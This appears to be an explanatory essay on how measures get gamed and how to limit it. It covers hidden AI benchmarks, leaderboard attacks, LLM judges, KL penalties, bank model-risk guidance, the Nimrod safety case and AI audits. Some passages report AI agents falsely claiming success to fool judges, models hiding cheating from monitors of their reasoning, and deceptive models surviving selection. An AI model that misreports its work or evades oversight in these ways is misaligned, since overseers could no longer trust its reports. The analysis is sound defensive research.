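Amazon's cloud business, AWS, combined hidden answers with decoy samples in a 2026 benchmark that tests whether AI models can distinguish code that is vulnerable to attack from code that only looks vulnerable. According to AWS's *The state of AI for security*, anyone can download all 14,822 samples, but AWS keeps the answers private and scores submissions itself. Only 9,695 samples count towards the score, and contestants can't tell them from the 5,127 decoys.

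Hiding the answers stops a model from memorising them during training, at least until someone works them out. Decoy samples make that more expensive, because anyone who hires experts to label the samples has to pay for about 53 per cent more labels.

But decoys wouldn't slow down Blum and Hardt's attack, because it doesn't depend on knowing which questions count. If AWS returned an exact score for each of 1,000 random submissions, the majority vote would reach about 57 per cent even with decoys. The decoys could help AWS detect the attack, because the score would rise on the counted samples and stay near 50 per cent on the rest. That comparison would be less reliable than Kaggle's, because AWS moves samples whose answers its reviewers dispute into the uncounted group, so some of the decoys may have wrong answers.

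The hidden answers might contain errors too, and outsiders can't check them. AWS reports that people reviewed 100 randomly chosen samples from the counted group and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to about 3 per cent of the samples, or roughly 290, could still have wrong answers.

AWS built the benchmark in a way that makes labelling errors more likely to survive. It discarded samples that leading models easily classified correctly, but a model that is right about a mislabelled sample will appear to be wrong, so this filter keeps the sample. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a high share of faulty problems among those its model failed. AWS's repeated blind reviews should remove many such errors, but only AWS can say how many are left.

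### Replacing the questions

Replacing a test's questions resets the number of past submissions to zero. If the host of the 4,000-question test replaced the questions after every 100 scores, the majority-vote attack could never gain more than about 3.6 points. Replacement also helps against contamination, because a model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when it was trained. Meta's *Vulnerability Exploitation* describes one of the company's security tests, which automatically generates random challenges before each run.

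If randomly generated challenges all come from the same template, a model can learn the template without learning much about security. Questions written by people are more varied but also more expensive. AWS used tens of billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to generate and refine its samples.

New questions can also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the test. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) acknowledges that even within ARC-AGI-1, the public puzzles have generally proved easier than the private ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that scores drop by 10 to 20 per cent from public to private puzzles and treats the drop as a failure to generalise, but some of it may be because the private puzzles are harder.

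*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ARC Prize deliberately made its private games much harder than the public ones, with different mechanics. Practising on the public games therefore helps less, but comparing the public and private scores no longer reveals overfitting. To get both benefits, a host could keep some private questions similar to the public ones and use only those in the comparison with public scores.

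### Several measures and their margins of error

Combining measures helps most when they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose the employer who picked the best of 100 candidates averages four equally noisy tests instead of relying on one:

| Tests used | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Four tests, errors correlated at 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Four tests, independent errors | 2.8 | 2.2 |

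With independent errors the winner is better and the score exaggerates less.

This calculation covers honest error but not gaming. Once people know the formula for the average, they can raise the average in whichever way is easiest. Separate minimums for each measure are harder to get around, because a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. In AWS's tests, two models with similar overall accuracy made very different errors. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 each classified about 77 to 78 per cent of samples correctly in one of their two trials. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the safe code and missed 34 per cent of the vulnerabilities, while Opus 5 wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the safe code and missed 5 per cent of the vulnerabilities. AWS considers a model fit for use only if both error rates are below 10 per cent, and none of the 12 models it tested met that standard.

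Publishing the margin of error with a score makes small gains less useful, though it doesn't stop anyone from gaming the score. In the photo competition, Blum and Hardt compared the top public entry with each of the next nine. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth differed from it significantly. *MS MARCO* (2021), an analysis of a search-engine benchmark, estimated that the public leader would come third or fourth, on average, on a private set of questions. Overfitting is one possible reason, but the private set had only 45 questions, so the ranking was bound to be unstable.

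A test's host can declare a tie whenever two scores are too close to tell apart given their uncertainty. A company would then gain nothing from submitting 27 versions of a model to find one that scores a few points higher by luck.

### Testing the judge on known failures

When an AI model marks the answers, the developer needs to know how often it passes bad ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. If 90 per cent of answers are good, a model that passes everything is right 90 per cent of the time but catches no bad answers. The developer should therefore give the model answers already known to be bad and count how many it passes.

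Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used such cases to improve a judge as well as to test it. Their AI agent handled simulated customer-service requests, and the state of the database afterwards showed whether it had done the job. Agents often fail such tasks but confidently confirm success at the end, which can fool a judge that reads only the conversation. Quinn and colleagues used conversations with known outcomes to rewrite the judge's instructions, then tested the judge on new conversations.

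The new judge passed 11.5 per cent of the failed attempts, compared with 17.3 per cent for a judge with general instructions. This is a reduction of a third, though the paper describes it as roughly half, and it comes entirely from three conversations. If the two judges were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore demonstrates the method but is weak evidence that it produces a better judge.

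The method takes a lot of work when failures are hard to confirm, which is often why the developer wanted an automatic judge. It also tests the judge only on known kinds of failure. A model trained to score well with the judge may fail in a new way, so the developer needs to keep adding recent failures to the set.

### Limiting the optimisation

Developers can also keep a flawed proxy but optimise for it less. In early stopping, they train a model against the proxy and regularly check the results with a better but more expensive measure, such as human ratings. They stop training when that measure levels off, even if the proxy score is still rising.

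The timing doesn't have to be exact. On the best-of-*n* curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, stopping at 80 per cent of the distance to the peak keeps 96 per cent of the possible gain, and stopping halfway keeps 75 per cent. Going twice as far as the peak loses all of it. A developer who isn't sure where the peak lies should therefore stop early. The ratings used to decide when to stop also become less reliable with use, like any other test, because choosing the best of 50 checkpoints partly selects for luck. An unbiased estimate of the final model's quality therefore needs new ratings.

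Another method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

training score = proxy score − λ × KL divergence

The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives a certain answer with probability *p*, making it always give that answer incurs a penalty of λ × ln(1/*p*). With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points for an answer that originally came up once in ten tries and 0.69 points for one that came up once in 1,000. A trick as rare as the second answer therefore has to raise the proxy score by more than 0.69 points to be worth adopting.

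The penalty depends on how rare an answer is, regardless of its quality, so it discourages an original solution as much as an original way to cheat. It barely discourages a bad habit that the starting model already has. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty affected the true reward much as early stopping did. Kwa and colleagues proved that it is also unreliable when the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors.

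### Keeping one signal out of training

A developer can also leave a useful signal out of the training score. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text sometimes reveals that a model is cheating or has detected that it is being tested. If training penalised such text, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating and stop mentioning it. The developer would see fewer signs of cheating in the reasoning either way. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the graders it uses in reinforcement learning do not see a model's reasoning.

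This preserves a way to detect cheating, which was also the purpose of Anthropic's held-out audits of misalignment. It doesn't prevent cheating, because the grader still rewards a model for fooling it.

The signal can still become less reliable if developers use it to decide which models to keep. Suppose a training method produces a deceptive model nine times out of ten, and a check of the reasoning catches 90 per cent of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. The developer discards every model that fails and trains another in the same way until one passes. Of every 100 models trained, 81 fail the check, and 9 of the 19 that pass are deceptive. The model the developer keeps therefore has a 47 per cent chance of being deceptive, even though nobody trained it on the reasoning. A developer who finds a failure has to change the training method instead of training another model in the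 same way.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping a test secret also hides it from people who might find its faults. OpenAI's engineers could read the problems and tests in SWE-bench Verified, so they were able to show that it rejected correct answers. The owner of a secret benchmark has to find such errors itself and may have little reason to look. AWS writes the questions, keeps the answers and marks the submissions for a benchmark on which it has tested one of its own models. There is no sign that it has favoured that model, which did poorly, but outsiders have to take the marking on trust.

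Keeping a test secret also leaves independent researchers with weaker evidence. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) used the 400 public puzzles because ARC Prize's hidden set wasn't open to experiments of its kind. It chose its settings using the same puzzles on which it reported its results. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) had only the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, and two of the models it tested came out after those games were published. Both papers say that their scores may not carry over to the hidden sets.

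A company whose model runs on its own servers has to receive the hidden questions to answer them, and could in principle save them. ARC Prize therefore calls the set it uses for such models "semi-private" and keeps a separate set for its competition. An academic who wants to check the hidden questions, however, never sees them.

Owners can reduce this problem by publishing questions after retiring them. Outsiders can then check the old questions for faults, which gives some idea of how carefully the owner wrote the new ones. But by then, customers and regulators may have relied on the scores for a year.

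## How can an organisation avoid managing to the number?

Most staff know how their employer measures them, because the measure is in the bonus formula or on a chart on the wall, so an organisation can't rely on keeping it secret. It can still change what it pays for, who questions the figures, and what evidence it demands before accepting a risk.

### A bonus for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation for why so many employees receive a fixed wage, even if bonuses would make them work harder. Most jobs contain several tasks, so a bonus for one of them changes how a worker divides her time as well as how hard she works. One example in the paper is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and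 drill the basic skills in the test.

Take a plant manager who prevents minor injuries, which the company counts, and looks after pipes and gauges, which it has no way of measuring. The simplest version of the model makes these assumptions:

1. An hour of work costs her the same effort whichever task she spends it on, and she will happily work up to a limit, say 40 hours a week, without a bonus.
2. The company benefits from both tasks but gets nothing if she ignores the equipment completely.
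3. The company pays her a fixed wage, plus a bonus in proportion to the measured result if it wants to.

Without a bonus, she doesn't mind how she divides her 40 hours, so she follows the company's instructions and it gets the best available mix. With any bonus, an hour spent on injuries pays her more than an hour on the equipment, so she moves all her time to injuries and the company's benefit falls to zero. The company therefore does best by paying no bonus, even if it can measure injuries perfectly.

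Few real managers would abandon the equipment for a few pounds. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived a formula for the milder case, in which more work on one task only partly displaces the other. In simplified notation:

best bonus rate = (M − d × U) / (1 + r × σ² × K)

M is the value to the company of an extra hour on the measured task, and U is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one. The displacement, *d*, is the time that an extra hour on the measured task takes away from the unmeasured one.

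Suppose an extra hour on injuries is worth £100 to the company and an extra hour on equipment £300. If the extra hour on injuries displaces half an hour of equipment work, the company gains £100 and loses £150, so the top of the formula is negative and any bonus makes the company worse off. If it displaces only 12 minutes, the company gains £100 and loses £60, so a modest bonus is worthwhile.

The bottom of the formula covers risk and grows with the manager's dislike of uncertain pay (*r*), the noise in the measure (σ²) and how quickly extra effort gets harder for her (K). A noisy measure makes part of her pay depend on chance, and the company has to compensate her for that. Since most of the variation in a firm's injury rate is due to chance, the formula suggests keeping the bonus small even when little equipment work is at stake.

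The company could also split the job. Under further assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a firm should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first. A refinery could pay one manager a bonus for preventing injuries and put another, on a flat salary, in charge of the pipes. The model doesn't account for the first manager's incentive to compete for the second one's budget.

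The mathematics is sound, but the evidence that firms benefit from following it is indirect. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed to fast-food chains, where franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. They also cited research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. Both patterns fit the theory, but they don't show that a flat wage protected the unmeasured work, and firms may have had other reasons for these arrangements.

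A flat wage also has a drawback when people won't willingly do a fair amount of unmeasured work, as the model assumes they will. Removing the bonus then just means less work. England's waiting-time targets put managers under heavy pressure over one measured task and still seem to have shortened waits. That is consistent with the theory, in which whether such pressure is worthwhile depends on what other work it displaces.

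### Letting managers choose the strategy

Pay can't be the whole explanation, because in some experiments people treated a measure as the goal (surrogation) even when nobody paid them for it. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) tested whether managers do this less when they have helped choose the strategy that the measures represent.

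Choosing the strategy reduced surrogation, but deliberating about it did not. The researchers had expected deliberation to account for much of the benefit. A firm that invites its managers to a day of discussion and then announces a strategy chosen elsewhere may therefore do very little to reduce surrogation.

In the paper's abstract, Choi and colleagues call involvement in the choice "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for reducing surrogation. It can't be necessary in general, because they had found a year earlier that paying managers on several measures also reduced surrogation. The claim makes more sense as a comparison between choosing and deliberating.

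This evidence is promising, but there is little of it, and it comes from an experiment rather than from firms that changed how they set strategy. The method also has limited reach, because a bank has one strategy and most of the thousands of people who work to its measures will never take part in choosing it. Those who do may become attached to their choice and defend it for too long, so it would be worth testing whether they also respond more slowly to bad news.

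### Effective challenge

If an organisation can't change how people see their own figures, it can ask someone else to question those figures. In April 2011 two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on "model risk", the harm from relying on a wrong model or using a sound one for the wrong purpose. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017 with technical changes.

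The guiding principle of the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) is "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people criticise a model and can get it changed. This depends on their incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should generally have no stake in whether a model passes, and the bank can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. They need to understand both the mathematics and the business, and they need the authority to take a problem past the developers to someone senior enough to fix it.

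The regulators had noticed that the people who use a model are poor critics of it. Traders will complain about a model that overstates their risk, but they are less likely to question one that gives them an advantage. Users may also decide a model is safe because decisions based on it have turned out well so far.

JPMorgan's change of VaR model in January 2012 was an early test of the guidance, which was then nine months old. The guidance warned that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk" and advised banks to compare the forecasts of an old model and its replacement with actual outcomes before switching. JPMorgan's model validation team approved the faulty model after the unit that wanted a lower figure pressed for approval.

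One failure doesn't show that the guidance was useless. Reviewers at other banks may have stopped plenty of bad models, but Senate reports don't cover losses that were prevented. Effective challenge addresses a real cause of failure, but the evidence that requiring it prevents losses is weak.

The guidance suggests that a bank can check its reviewers by looking for cases in which they got a model changed. Such cases are harder to fake than a job title. But if the bank rewarded reviewers for the number of changes, they could raise that number by asking for trivial ones.

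### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), letter SR 26-2, drops much of the detail but keeps effective challenge, which it describes in similar terms as the work of people with expertise, independence and the standing to get changes made. It also keeps the main parts of validation: examining a model's design, comparing its output with real outcomes and monitoring it in use.

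| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data, with other controls | Also possible for "an urgent business need", with other controls |
| Spreadsheets | Singled out as risky | Simple arithmetic in them doesn't count as a model |
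| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Banks it mainly concerns | In the FDIC's version, those with at least $1bn in assets | Those with over $30bn in assets |
| Failure to comply | Examiners long treated the text as if it were law | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The law firm Davis Polk (2026), the source for how examiners behaved under the old guidance, adds that many people found the 2011 text too prescriptive. Their criticism was reasonable, because a bank that has to review every model every year may spend as much care on a minor marketing forecast as on the model behind its VaR. A completed review is also itself a proxy for a sound model, and reviewing can become a formality that staff carry out for the examiner.

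Other changes look less wise given the London Whale. Traders whose VaR is over its limit might well claim an urgent business need for a new model. JPMorgan's VaR model as a whole would still count as a model under the new definition, because it rested on statistical theory, but the mistake in it was a division in a spreadsheet. A bank that read the definition narrowly could exempt such a step from independent review.

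Supervisors can still act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. But they may find it hard to show that a practice is unsound before it has cost the bank money, when a warning would be most useful.

The regulators excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out their own controls for now. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the new text, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The old principles would apply to a chatbot's safety score with little adaptation, so the regulators probably doubted the technical checks more than the need for independent critics. The new guidance is too recent for anyone to know whether banks' models will get better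 or worse under it.

### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

Independent critics need a better question than "Is this number right?" A VaR figure is only as good as its estimate of how likely large losses are, and a more cautious estimate doesn't necessarily help. According to the FDIC text, even an extreme value may not be conservative if it comes from a badly estimated distribution.

In a stress test, a bank picks a bad event, such as a sharp fall in house prices, and works out how much it would lose, without relying on the event's probability. In a reverse stress test, the bank starts with a failure, such as a loss large enough to bankrupt it, and works back to the events that could cause that failure.

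Suppose a trading desk can't afford to lose more than $500m. It has bought credit protection that would lose $1bn in a strong recovery, and has sold other protection that it expects to make back 90 per cent of that loss. The desk then triples both positions.

| | Original size | Three times the size |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test: loss in a strong recovery if the offset is 90% | $100m | $300m |
| Reverse stress test: offset at which the loss reaches $500m | 50% | 83% |

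The larger position still passes the stress test with $200m to spare, but the reverse test shows the danger much more clearly. At the original size, the hedge would have to lose almost half its effectiveness before the desk was in trouble, but now a fall in the offset from 90 to 83 per cent is enough. The desk's managers can then ask how often the offset has been that low, which is more useful than arguing about the shape of a distribution.

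The one limit that JPMorgan's managers obeyed in 2012 was based on a simple stress test that moved every credit spread by the same proportion. The test therefore didn't measure the risk that the two sides of the bank's hedge would stop moving together, which is what caused the loss.

Stress tests usually have the weakness that they cover only the events somebody chose, and the people who choose may prefer events the organisation can survive. Starting from a fixed failure and working backwards to its causes removes some of that freedom. At Texas City, a team that started from "the tower overflows" would soon have looked up how high the liquid normally rose during a startup. But a team can also find the right cause and dismiss it as far-fetched, and no calculation prevents that.

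The logical case for reverse stress tests is strong, but there is much less evidence that they work. An organisation that runs one and survives might have survived anyway. The method at least takes little effort to try, and it can reveal a specific fault that someone can check.

### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

A safety case is a written, structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, the operators of railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft have had to prepare them. In principle, a safety case is a good defence against managing to a number, because the author has to explain why a figure supports the conclusion.

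On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft whose design dated from the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire-suppression system. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which a defence company, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up between 2001 and 2005. Its executive summary, reproduced online as Haddon Cave's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls this document "a lamentable job from start to finish":

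- BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both.
- At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.
- The project team did not read the company's reports carefully. It later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".
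- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than its length suggested. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, and the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so the relevant record was roughly half as long. The Air Force had also been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. Earlier warnings included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a burst hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

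He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. This claim is fairly convincing, even allowing for hindsight, because the hazard was already on the list and somebody only had to finish assessing it.

### Repairing the safety case

Problems like those in the Nimrod case were common. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, lists a dozen common faults of military safety cases. Authors gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have visited the aircraft wrote long documents that justified their invoices. Auditors checked the process for producing a safety case and ignored its substance. Haddon-Cave also recalled that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints several years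 before the Nimrod was lost.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted to fix them. He proposed shorter documents, written in-house with a major role for the crews who fly and maintain the aircraft. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' home base had known that the aircraft had a safety case. He also wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. According to UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator created after the review, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

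Writing the document in-house conflicts less than it seems to with effective challenge, which depends on keeping critics separate from writers. Crews know where fuel drips, so they should help to write the argument. Somebody with no stake in the answer should then look for its flaws. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave cites, observed that organisations too often lack the skill of challenging an argument.

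Another proposed repair is to record, next to each claim, what would defeat it. Suppose the claim is that fuel can't reach the hot pipe. An engineer would list the ways in which it could be false:

1. Fuel overflows during air-to-air refuelling and runs into the bay.
2. A fuel coupling near the pipe leaks.
3. A hot-air leak damages the seals of the fuel system.

Each objection needs evidence against it, and any objection without such evidence stays on the page as unanswered. This counters a habit Haddon-Cave described, where the author sets out to prove that the aircraft is safe and collects whatever evidence supports that.

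The Nimrod's history also suggests that listing objections is not enough. The safety case marked the fatal hazard "Open", meaning unfinished, but people still signed it. A record of possible defeaters would have helped only if the person signing had seen it and any unanswered defeater had blocked approval. Even then, the project team could have closed a defeater on poor grounds, much as it rated the hazard "Tolerable".

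Sujan and colleagues (2016) note that other researchers have found little evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory tool. The Nimrod is good evidence that a safety case can create false confidence. The proposed fixes follow sensibly from what went wrong, but they remain largely untested.

### Outside evaluators and AI audits

AI companies are trying a version of independent challenge. In September 2026, leading developers pledged to embed outside evaluators in their work, as Anthropic plans to do with METR. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

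An outside evaluator who gets a finished model and a few days to test it has to trust the developer about how the model was trained and what earlier tests found. An embedded evaluator can look for results that were left out of the report. But access gives evaluators only information, and they also need influence. A developer that can approve an evaluator's report before publication, as OpenAI could with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, might use that right to soften the findings. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff for months may also come to share the staff's view of what counts as a serious problem.

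A company can't drop a legal duty when the findings become awkward, as it could a pledge, but a legal duty doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. QinetiQ was independent and had a formal role, yet it approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading it. An AI audit could fail in the same way if the auditor only confirms that the developer has a safety policy and has filled in the forms.

Neither arrangement has a track record, because the pledges are weeks old and the Illinois requirement won't apply for more than a year. But developers could test their evaluators without waiting for a disaster, by planting flaws in an auditing game or hiding damaging results in the records, then counting how many the evaluators find. Even an evaluator who found all ten of ten planted flaws might miss up to about one in four, at 95 per cent confidence, and real flaws may be harder to find than the ones colleagues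 think of planting. Finding only three would be strong evidence that the evaluator misses many flaws.
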